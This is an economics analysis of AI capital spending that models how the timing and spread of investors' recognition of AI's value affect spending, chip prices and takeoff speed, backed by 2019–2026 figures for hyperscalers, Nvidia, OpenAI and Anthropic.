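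Shared news can produce a sudden jump even when b is zero. If one demonstration convinces every company that v is 16% rather than 12%, the share of companies investing rises from 20% to 60% straight away. If companies instead reach that conclusion through their own trials, at different times over the next four years, the rise is spread over those four years.

Caballero has since described a feedback that works through the whole economy. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. In the long run the interest rate is

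R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future and θ is the strength of their wish to save. If ρ is 6% and θW rises from 0.5 to 2, the interest rate falls from 4% to 2%. Cheaper money makes it worthwhile to keep more AI capital, so the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of investment, with a threshold in between.

In Caballero's model, rational investors who start at the low level of capital stay there. The economy needs a period of excessive optimism to pass the threshold, during which interest rates rise because everyone wants to invest. If investors become disappointed too early, the economy falls back. If they become disappointed later, AI share prices drop, but the data centres remain and the higher level of capital sustains itself. Spending could therefore jump and stay high even though the beliefs behind the jump were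 wrong. But all investors in the model hold the same belief, so it is no evidence about whether real investors will change their minds together.

### Whether AI's big spenders react to one another

Some executives have said waiting is too risky. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*, another post on Dubach's blog. This suggests that Alphabet was willing to build near the break-even point. It is weaker evidence that Alphabet was reacting to rivals, since a company that expected strong demand would also worry about building too little. Executives also have a reason to make large budgets sound prudent.

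The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital puts more weight on rivalry. Its article *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes cloud companies as defending a $250 billion market, and whenever Microsoft increases its spending, Amazon has a reason to do the same. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) also calls cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because those that don't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers.

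Defensive spending makes b positive. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, lasts five years and costs $10 billion a year to run, and the company needs a 10% return. It has to bring in

$100 billion ÷ 5 + $10 billion + 0.10 × $100 billion = $40 billion a year.

If the data centre earns only $30 billion, the company shouldn't build it. But if rivals are building and the company would otherwise lose $15 billion a year of existing profit, it should build, even though the data centre never pays for itself in the usual sense.

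Shareholders push companies both to limit spending and to keep up with rivals. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after it missed revenue forecasts and reported negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The article describes investors as worried about both overspending and falling behind. Alphabet still said that its capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027. Fear of rivals could explain the planned increase, but so could Alphabet's cloud revenue, which had more than doubled in a year.

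The evidence on financing is more direct. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the cloud company's computing. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to buying Amazon's cloud services and Trainium AI chips. The developer's budget grows when its supplier recognises AI's value, so two decisions that look separate both depend on the supplier's judgement.

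Financing of this kind also makes sales a less reliable sign of demand. If Amazon put $10 billion into a developer that spent all of it on Amazon's chips, other companies would see $10 billion of new sales and might take them for outside demand. In Chamley and Gale's model, companies invest in a surge because they learn something true from one another, but here some of them could invest because of sales that Amazon had funded itself.

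Customers' commitments can also pay for a supplier's expansion. Nebius, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, plans $40 billion to $45 billion of capital expenditure in 2027. It expects customers' prepayments and loans backed by their contracts to cover 75% to 85% of that, or about $30 billion to $38 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End*. Prepayments on the deals it signed in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered the related spending, compared with 50–60% a quarter earlier. A company whose customers pay in advance doesn't need strong views of its own about AI, so it can expand soon after they decide to. UBS considers the debt of such companies a weak point, since repayment depends on customers renewing their contracts.

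All of these links make a step more likely, but it is unclear how much of the rise in spending at the largest companies comes from matching rivals. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began spending substantially more on AI infrastructure in 2023, while Apple did not. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the four could have been responding to its release rather than to each other. Apple's caution suggests that neither the release nor its rivals' spending was enough to move a company with no large cloud business to protect.

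The companies' spending plans for 2026 also rose together. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a post on his blog Platformonomics, compares the plans in January with those in July. Amazon's rose by 10%, from $200 billion to $220 billion, and the midpoints of Google's and Meta's ranges rose by 11% and 10%. Microsoft's rose too, but its January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate. The similar increases could be explained by the companies matching each other, by their common suppliers raising prices, or by all of them seeing the same growth in demand.

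A change that one company made for its own reasons would better test whether rivals copy each other. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion, or about 3%, because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Amazon and Google left their plans alone, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. If rivals copied every move, at least one should have cut too. But the delay had no bearing on what AI was worth, so they had little reason to follow. Nobody yet knows what they would do if one of the five decided it had overestimated AI.

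## What the shape of recognition changes in spending and takeoff forecasts

Two forecasts can assume the same growth in AI spending before and after recognition but differ on whether everyone recognises AI's value at once. This difference affects total spending several years ahead less than the date of recognition does. It matters more for the largest training run, the length of takeoff and the price of computation.

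### One example, three paths

This example uses illustrative numbers and an eight-year forecast. Spending starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year before recognition and 0.6 a year afterwards, equivalent to annual growth of 22% and 82%.

Suppose first that everyone recognises AI's value in year 4. Spending grows slowly for four years and quickly for four:

S(8) = e^(0.2 × 4) × e^(0.6 × 4) = e^3.2 ≈ 24.5

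Now suppose that three groups each account for a third of the spending and recognise AI's value in years 2, 4 and 6. A group that does so in year T multiplies its spending over the eight years by

e^(0.2T + 0.6(8 − T)) = e^(4.8 − 0.4T)

which is 54.6 for the early group, 24.5 for the middle one and 11.0 for the late one. The average is 30.1, or 23% more than with one switch.

The total is higher, even though the average date of recognition is still year 4, because recognizing AI two years early adds more to a group's final spending than recognizing it two years late removes. Moving two years early multiplies the group's 24.5 by 2.2, which adds 30, and moving two years late divides it by 2.2, which removes 13.5. Total spending is growing at 0.6 a year by then, so the extra 23% equals about four months of growth (ln 1.23 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.34 years).

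The staggered path is furthest ahead in year 4, when the early group has been growing quickly for two years. The staggered path's total is then 3.1, against 2.2 with one switch, a lead of 41%. The lead shrinks over the next two years because the late group is still growing slowly, and it stays at 23% once everyone is growing at the same rate.

The last case is gradual recognition, in which the growth rate climbs along an S-curve centred on year 4:

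g(t) = 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − 4)))

The curve has a width of one year, which sets how steep it is. The growth rate is 0.25 in year 2, 0.4 in year 4 and 0.55 in year 6, and it takes about 4.4 years to get from a tenth to nine tenths of the way up. Adding up the growth from the start to year t gives

ln S(t) = 0.2t + 0.4 × ln[(1 + e^(t − 4)) ÷ (1 + e^(−4))]

In year 8 the fraction in square brackets is exactly e^4, so ln S = 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 and spending is again 24.5. In year 4 spending is 2.9, about 1.3 times the one-switch figure, because the growth rate has already started rising. It finishes rising after year 4, so growth then lags the one-switch case. Because the curve is symmetric, the growth lost after year 4 equals the growth gained before it.

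| Year | One switch in year 4 | Groups in years 2, 4 and 6 | S-curve centred on year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 |
| Total spent over the eight years | 43 | 53 | 45 |

If recognition is gradual, a forecaster who models it as one switch would get year 8 right but year 4 badly wrong. Someone checking the forecast in year 4 might conclude that the growth rates were too low and raise them, which would make the forecast for year 8 too high.

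### Dates and sizes matter more than shape

Moving the single switch from year 4 to year 3 raises spending in year 8 by 49%, because it adds one year at the faster growth rate (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Raising the later growth rate from 0.6 to 0.7 has the same effect. Spreading recognition over four years raises spending by 23%, about the same as moving the single switch six months earlier. Nobody can predict the date of recognition to within six months, so uncertainty about the date outweighs the error from choosing the wrong shape.

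The extra 23% also depends on the groups being equally large. If the early group had 10% of the spending at the start and the others had 45% each, spending would reach 21.5 by year 8, 12% to 13% less than with one switch. Staggered recognition raises the total only if the early group already controls a large share of the spending.

The gain from staggering also grows roughly with the square of the rise in the growth rate. Davidson's hardware research spending has a smaller rise, from 4% to 17% a year, so the same stagger would add only about 2%. One switch is a good approximation when spending accelerates this little.

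Takeoff forecasts are even less sensitive to the total, because they are made in orders of magnitude. An extra 23% is 0.09 orders of magnitude, while Davidson's best guess for the gap is four. At his average pace of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the extra 23% is about two months' progress.

### The largest run follows the earliest large spender

Takeoff depends on the largest training run, which one developer usually pays for, so total spending can be a poor guide to takeoff. Suppose that each group in the example has a leading developer, that all three developers start with the same budget, and that each spends a fixed share of its group's money on its biggest run. The early group's developer then has the largest run, and by year 8 that run costs 2.2 times as much as the largest run would with one switch. The difference is 0.35 orders of magnitude, or about eight months of progress at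 Davidson's average pace. A forecast based on the average of the groups would have given two months.

The early developer also has to be large to affect the largest run, however certain it is of AI's value. Its two-year head start makes its spending 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. If it began with less than 45% of the budget of a rival in the middle group, it would still be behind when the rival started to grow at the same rate, and would never catch up.

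Higher prices would reduce the early developer's lead. If it had to pay 50% more per chip to get so many at short notice, its run would be 1.5 times as large as with one switch, rather than 2.2 times. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* ignores the way rising demand would push up chip prices, and treats spending on computation as if it were simply the number of chips in the world.

### Room to scale

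A developer can make its training run much larger without waiting for new chips by using more of the chips that already exist. Davidson bases his estimate of how far this could go on work by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics processors, the kind developers use for AI, could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP running nonstop for a year, or about 2 × 10²⁹ together with the many weaker processors in phones and other devices. Davidson thinks either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

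Davidson caps one run's share of the world's yearly computing power at 10%, which sets a ceiling of 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer could reach it by using 30% of the world's computing power for four months. The largest public run by July 2022 had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers could have made it 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Davidson expects this room for growth to fall from three or four orders of magnitude to one or two by 2030.

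The room left to scale up when takeoff begins depends on how hard AI is to build. Davidson calculates that a $1 billion training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. If that were enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, takeoff would start by 2030, with one to three orders of magnitude of room. If reaching 20% took more, as in his best guess of 10³² effective FLOP, takeoff would start later, with one or two orders of magnitude of room.

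The effect on takeoff is large. Suppose that, without AI's help with research, the effective compute of the largest training run grows at Davidson's rates of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while there is room to scale up quickly and 0.4 afterwards.

| Room left at the 20% mark | Takeoff with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Takeoff with a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1 order of magnitude | 7.5 years | 2.9 years |
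| 2 orders of magnitude | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

With a gap of two, the second order of magnitude makes no difference, because AI can do every task before developers have used up the first. With a gap of four, it saves almost two years. The effect of one input therefore depends on the value of another, and a test that changes one input at a time can miss this. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's report, makes the same criticism of his sensitivity analysis. It recommends averaging over the other inputs instead of fixing them at their defaults, and testing pairs of inputs together.

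Davidson's thousands of simulations vary all the inputs at once. His summary for Open Philanthropy attributes most of the takeoffs shorter than a year to two things: a small gap combined with plenty of room to scale up the largest training run, and AI that has already automated much of AI research by the time takeoff starts. He also ran the simulations with a lower median estimate of the compute that full automation needs, about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. This is partly because a lower requirement leaves less space for a large gap, and partly because AI that is easy to build arrives while the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips.

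The speed of the scale-up is also very uncertain. Davidson's central guesses are that the share will rise tenfold in two to three years, but he can imagine a determined effort raising it a hundredfold in one year, or engineering problems limiting the rise to tenfold in four years. At the fastest rate, a developer with room to scale up by two orders of magnitude could close a gap of the same size in about ten months.

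### Recognition before takeoff and during it

Davidson assumes that recognition has already happened when takeoff begins, but adds that this "need not be true". To see the effect of this assumption, suppose today's largest run is two orders of magnitude short of the 20% mark, full automation is four orders of magnitude beyond that mark, and there is one order of magnitude of room. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year before recognition, which is roughly what Davidson's figures imply if the largest run's share of the world's chips is constant. After recognition, it grows by 0.7 a year until the room is gone, then by 0.4.

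| When recognition happens | AI reaches the 20% mark | Full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 2.9 | Year 12.5 | 9.6 years |
| Two years before the 20% mark | Year 4.0 | Year 13.0 | 9.0 years |
| At the 20% mark | Year 6.7 | Year 14.2 | 7.5 years |
| Two years after it | Year 6.7 | Year 14.7 | 8.0 years |
| Five years after it | Year 6.7 | Year 15.4 | 8.8 years |

Early recognition brings every date forward. It also lengthens takeoff, because developers do most of their fast scaling before the 20% mark, when takeoff starts, so the start moves forward by more than the end. Takeoff is shortest when recognition coincides with the 20% mark, because all of the fast scaling then happens during takeoff.

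Recognition a few years into takeoff also makes takeoff shorter than recognition today would, though by less, because the first few years are slow. For several years, AI would be able to do a fifth of cognitive work while spending hardly responded, and then most of the acceleration would come at once. People watching for a gradual build-up in spending would have little warning.

Staggered recognition falls between the rows of this table. If developers move long before chip makers, they use up the spare share early, but if chip makers move first, takeoff can be very fast. A forecast with only one recognition date cannot distinguish these two cases, and total spending might look much the same in both.

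AI's help with research would change the first row of the table the most. AI that reaches the 20% mark four years sooner can start helping to design chips and algorithms four years sooner, so full automation should come earlier than year 12.5. Davidson describes a general trade-off in which, for a given requirement for full automation, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because weaker but useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research.

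In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer suggests measuring takeoff from recognition itself, so that readers have one less concept to follow. That would make the table's differences easier to overlook. It would also give takeoff several starting dates if recognition came at different times for developers, lenders and governments.

### When automation raises spending

In the worked example, the early group's actions don't affect when the others recognise AI's value. In practice, its larger training runs should produce better AI, which persuades the others. If the early group still moves in year 2 but its results bring the middle and late groups forward by a year each, to years 3 and 5, spending reaches 35.9 by year 8. That is 46% more than with one switch, compared with 23% more in the original example.

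Feedback can also work without any triggers, if spending grows faster the better AI becomes. Suppose

growth rate of spending = g₀ + k × ln(effective compute)

and two forecasts use the same g₀, the same k and the same progress in algorithms and chips. The only thing that can separate their effective compute is then their spending. If d is the difference between the logarithms of spending in the two forecasts, it grows at the rate k:

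d(t) = d(0) × e^(kt)

If k = 0.1, ten times as much effective compute adds 0.23 to the growth rate of spending. A lead of 41%, like the one in year 4 of the example, grows to 67% after four more years and 114% after eight. Without the feedback, it would stay at 41%.

When two spending paths follow the same growth rule, the one behind is roughly the same path some months later. That lag does not have to grow, but as growth gets faster, it corresponds to a growing difference in spending. A small early difference therefore matters a great deal to questions such as which company or country is ahead at a given moment, and less to a forecast of the year in which AI reaches some level.

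Davidson's model has feedback of this sort, and it starts weak. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he works out a simplified version in which AI adds

0.5 × (share of tasks automated) × (growth rate of effective compute)

to the growth rate of world output. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI that has automated 6% of tasks adds three percentage points, 20% adds ten, and 60% adds thirty. Bottlenecks would lower all of these figures. Spending on chips then rises by the same number of points as output. Davidson considers that cautious, because people would probably direct AI towards making chips ahead of most other things. With so little feedback at the 6% threshold, differences in the shape of recognition get little amplification in the first years after it.

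The feedback is strong by the end of takeoff. Davidson finds that AI's contribution shortens the time from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, and his toy model gives the same number. Let x be the fraction of the gap still to cross, running from 1 to 0, and let the speed be 1/x, so that progress is ten times as fast with a tenth of the gap left as it was at the start. Crossing the last fraction f takes f²/2 units of time, compared with f at constant speed, so the feedback shortens it by a factor of 2/f. For the last 80% of the gap, that factor is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. The match with the simulation may be partly luck, but the toy model explains why most of the saving comes late.

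#### What delays do to the feedback

The reviewer makes the useful objection that Davidson's model has no delay between developing AI and using it. Growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, which can't happen if companies always need some minimum time to reorganise their work. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that delays will shrink or to put real ones into the model.

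With stronger feedback (k = 1), the difference d grows about 2.7-fold each year if better AI raises spending immediately, about 1.8-fold if the effect takes a year to arrive, and about 1.5-fold if it takes two years. Delays matter most when the feedback would otherwise be fast. With k = 0.1, a one-year delay makes hardly any difference.

Feedback through software should respond to recognition much sooner than feedback through hardware. Davidson points out that a developer can use a better algorithm on all its existing chips straight away, whereas a better chip design helps only after manufacturers have made the chips, and sometimes only after they have built new equipment. Davidson expects few obstacles to using AI inside AI companies and chip factories, because they don't have to win over customers or regulators. That is probably right for software research, but a chip factory has more physical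 work to do and more to lose from a mistake.

### The hardware delay

Hardware research responds most slowly because its progress depends on cumulative spending. If annual research spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time, the total spent so far equals 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years of spending at the current rate. If annual spending then suddenly starts to grow at 17%, the extra spending is at first tiny compared with that total.

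With annual spending of 1 at the moment of recognition, cumulative spending t years later is

K(t) = 20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17

and its growth rate is annual spending divided by this total, or e^(0.17t) ÷ K(t). Setting the growth rate to 10% and solving gives t ≈ 7.3 years, close to the figure of about eight years in Davidson's summary. He therefore expects FLOP per dollar to go on doubling about every three years at first, and then to speed up.

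A one-off rise in the level of spending speeds up cumulative spending immediately. If research budgets double at the moment of recognition and then grow at 17% a year, annual spending starts at 2 against cumulative spending of 20. Cumulative spending therefore grows at 10% a year from the first day, instead of reaching that rate in year 7.

| Years after recognition | Growth of cumulative spending, no jump | Growth of cumulative spending, budgets double at once |
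|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 14.4% |

If each doubling of cumulative spending kept bringing five doublings of FLOP per dollar, as Davidson estimates, FLOP per dollar would rise over eight years by about 7-fold with no recognition, 22-fold with faster growth in research budgets, and 144-fold with an initial doubling of those budgets as well. The initial doubling alone adds 0.8 orders of magnitude, nine times what the staggered path gained over the single switch in the worked example. For hardware, representing recognition only as a change in the growth rate therefore affects the forecast much more than picking a single date.

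The 144-fold figure is an upper limit. Davidson's full model assumes that research returns fall as chips approach physical limits. Davidson also isn't sure that the industry could make good use of a sudden doubling of its budget. If companies spent the extra money on higher pay for the same engineers, progress wouldn't speed up. And if many more researchers work at once, they get in each other's way and duplicate work. Davidson ranks the size of this last effect as the third most important input for takeoff speed.

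The delay would be shorter for a younger field. If spending on AI-chip research alone had been growing at 30% a year, the total so far would equal only about three years of current spending, and a change in budgets would affect the total almost at once. Davidson thinks this narrow measure is probably more relevant in the short run, while designers can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI. He thinks the broad measure is probably more relevant in the long run, when progress needs entirely new kinds of hardware. His model uses the broad measure, so it may underestimate how soon recognition would make computation cheaper.

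Staggered recognition also slows growth in FLOP per dollar. If chip makers raise their research spending two years after everyone else, without a jump, FLOP per dollar rises about 13-fold over the eight years instead of 22-fold. The difference is 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about six months of takeoff at the slower pace of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

### When automated factories build more factories

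In all of these cases, recognition changes how fast spending grows. This may no longer hold once AI and robots can do all the work in factories, in power plants and on building sites. Investors could then set up an automated sector that uses its own output to expand. Economists sometimes call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Investors' willingness to pay would affect how soon the sector becomes large, but its long-run growth rate would depend on its technology.

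Suppose the automated sector has capital K and reinvests everything it makes, which lets it grow at a rate r. The rest of the economy has a constant output Y and sends a share s of it to the automated sector every year. Then

dK/dt = rK + sY

and, starting from nothing,

K(t) = (sY ÷ r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

Once t is large, the sector grows at r whatever the value of s. To find out when total output has doubled, let v be the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The automated sector matches the old economy when K = vY, which happens at

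T = ln(1 + rv ÷ s) ÷ r

For example, with r = 0.5 and v = 3, the sector doubles about every 1.4 years and needs $3 of capital for each dollar of annual output.

| Share of output sent to the automated sector | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.6 |
| 1% | 10.0 |
| 13% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.6 |

The United States invests roughly 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and housing, so the third row represents investors redirecting nearly all of that. The first row represents hardly any investor interest, yet output still doubles within 15 years. When the share of output redirected is small, a tenfold increase saves about 4.6 years, but raising it from 13% to 30% saves only a year and a half.

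A small group of believers could therefore start an industrial explosion without waiting for everyone else to agree, though staggered recognition would slow it somewhat. If investors sent 1% for the first two years and 13% after that, output would double after 6.8 years rather than 5.1, so the two-year wait would delay the doubling by 1.7 years.

The formula is too optimistic about large shares because it assumes every dollar can immediately become robots and power plants. Most of a rich economy produces consumer goods and services, and its makers of machinery, metals and electricity would have to expand before they could absorb so much money. Beyond some point, extra investment would mainly raise prices.

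Unlike the share of output that investors contribute, construction time changes long-run growth. If new factories and power plants take six months to start producing, the growth rate in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. If they take a year, it falls to about 0.35, and output in the automated sector doubles every two years instead of every 1.4 years.

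## AI spending by companies and governments, 2019 to 2026

The worked examples of recognition used invented growth rates. Company accounts and public budgets provide real ones and show roughly when each group's spending began to grow quickly. The main candidates for the date of recognition are November 2022, when ChatGPT was released; early 2025, when companies and governments announced very large AI projects; and early 2026, when demand for AI systems jumped.

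News reports mix money that companies have spent, committed, planned and announced. Spent money has already paid for something, such as a chip or a building. Committed money is covered by a signed contract, planned money appears in a forecast to shareholders, and announced money appears only in a press release. Plans change every quarter, and an announcement may cover ten years and rely on money that nobody has raised.

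### Capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

The longest record covers the four biggest hyperscalers.

| Year | Combined capital expenditure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $24 billion | |
| 2019 | about $70 billion | |
| 2020 | $94 billion | about 35% |
| 2021 | about $128 billion | about 35% |
| 2022 | about $151 billion | just under 20% |
| 2023 | $155 billion | little change |
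| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | about 75% |

The totals for 2015 and 2020 come from Voronoi, a site for data graphics. The 2019, 2021 and 2022 totals are rounded sums of the cash purchases of property and equipment in the companies' annual reports. The figures from 2023 on are Fitzgerald's, including those in *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on his blog, Platformonomics. His measure is slightly wider because it includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases.

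Spending grew by about 30% a year from 2015 to 2022 (a continuous rate of about 0.26), stalled in 2023 and then grew by more than 60% a year (about 0.5). Total spending hardly rose in the first full year after ChatGPT came out, although John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since the release. The stall was partly due to Amazon, which was cutting back after building too much during the pandemic. Fitzgerald counts two years of falling spending at Amazon before it grew again in 2024.

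Since the break, growth has been steady. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts it at 70% a year for the same four companies plus Oracle since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On that trend, the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. The plans of the four companies other than Oracle already come within $30 billion to $50 billion of that total. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025), which covers more companies, found growth of 72% both for the second quarter of 2025 and for the four quarters up to then. Neither series has an obvious break in early 2025.

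Companies kept revising their plans upwards. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that early in 2025 Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion that year, up from $52.5 billion. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that a year later it planned to double its spending to nearly $185 billion, so it must have spent about $92 billion in 2025, 23% more than planned. The four companies' combined plans for 2026 also grew by about 14% between January and October. Managers who had fully recognised AI's value in 2023 should have needed fewer revisions, though rising prices or unexpectedly quick deliveries could also explain the increases.

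#### The third quarter of 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent a record $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft about $45 billion and Meta $34.9 billion.

Spending in a single quarter can be a misleading guide to the full year. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reported that Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was some $20 billion above analysts' estimates, but the company kept its forecast of $220 billion for the year. It had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $44 billion for the fourth quarter. Amazon will therefore exceed its forecast unless its spending falls by more than 40% in that quarter.

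The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, barring a deliberate slowdown in AI development. That would be a rise of about 37%, half the growth rate of 2026 and not far above the rate before ChatGPT. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to raise its capital expenditure much faster, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

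#### Problems of measurement

Estimates of the four companies' spending in the same year can differ by more than $50 billion. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for 2025, while Fitzgerald's figure is $416 billion. The $650 billion that Bloomberg expected for 2026 was therefore a rise of 81% from Bloomberg's count but 56% from Fitzgerald's. A forecaster who switches measures partway through a series can create or hide a break in the data.

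Accounting changes also explain some of Microsoft's apparent restraint in spending. According to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, Microsoft now counts some data-centre leases as operating leases, which fall outside capital expenditure, but says its underlying plans are otherwise unchanged.

Capital expenditure also includes things that have nothing to do with AI. Only about two thirds of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to its cloud business. A company that moved money from warehouses to AI chips would have recognised AI's value without spending any more in total.

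#### Running out of cash

Until 2026 the hyperscalers could pay for this growth out of their own income. Epoch AI found that from mid-2023 to early 2026, cash spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would equal operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Spending caught up with the money coming in almost exactly when expected. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies other than Oracle spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

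Growth beyond this point needs outside money. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell securities worth $85 billion and that Meta has announced plans for $95 billion, with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. In a model with separate recognition dates, lenders mattered little to hyperscalers in 2023 but could determine how fast hyperscalers' spending grows by 2027.

### Nvidia's sales

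Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for AI, and its data-centre revenue follows AI spending more closely than capital expenditure does. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects the revenue figures from the company's accounts. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (mostly 2022) | $15.0 billion | |
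| Fiscal 2024 (mostly 2023) | $47.5 billion | 217% |
| Fiscal 2025 (mostly 2024) | $115.3 billion | 143% |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | about 60% a year |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 110% on the same quarter of 2025 |

The 60% is an estimate based on average quarterly revenue, which was 52% higher in the 2025 period than in fiscal 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are about ten and a half months apart.

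Nvidia's sales more than tripled in 2023, while the four hyperscalers' total capital expenditure barely changed. Some of Nvidia's extra revenue came from other buyers, and some probably came from hyperscalers that cut back on other things. Using total capital expenditure to date the economic recognition of AI would therefore place it about a year too late.

Growth then slowed for two years, partly because of American export controls, and picked up again in 2026. According to Epoch AI, China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the United States banned exports of the H20, the main chip Nvidia sold in China, in April 2025.

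In Nvidia's latest quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, up 71% from a year earlier, while smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, up 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These other buyers' share of the sales rose from about 31% to 44%. This looks like a second group recognising AI's value two or three years after the first. But smaller clouds also rent computing power to hyperscalers and AI developers, so some of their purchases may reflect the same customers' demand. Nvidia's figures also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

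### OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers' revenue has grown faster than any of the spending above. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than tripled in 2025 to over $20 billion. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion, which implies growth at about the same pace as in 2025. Axios then reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue rose by three quarters in under two months. They probably measure slightly different things or one is wrong, so they are weak evidence that growth has sped up.

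The evidence for Anthropic is stronger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in May. Anthropic had planned its capacity for 10-fold annual growth. Over one quarter, 80-fold annual growth triples demand (80^¼ ≈ 3.0), while the plan allowed for a 78% rise (10^¼ ≈ 1.78), so demand at the end of the quarter was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for. By the end of July its annualised revenue was above $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters in August.

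This is the sharpest break in the record, and it came from customer demand. A developer with more demand than it can serve has good reason to buy more computing power, but Anthropic couldn't have tripled its data centres in a quarter. Spending in response to this demand would show up months or years later, partly in the accounts of the cloud companies that Anthropic rents from.

Developers' spending commitments are much larger than their revenue. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times its annualised revenue at the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term cloud contracts, so the cloud company pays for the chips up front and OpenAI pays as it uses them. Epoch AI also finds that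 OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so their share is rising, as Davidson expected to happen with recognition.

### Contracts signed but not yet paid

Commitments by the larger companies have also grown very quickly, and they usually move before spending does.

| Company or group | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, September 2026 | $924 billion | Future purchases over several years |
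| Alphabet, September 2026 | $152 billion | Leases that have not started and other obligations |
| Hyperscalers, February 2026 | about $662 billion | Data-centre leases that have not started |
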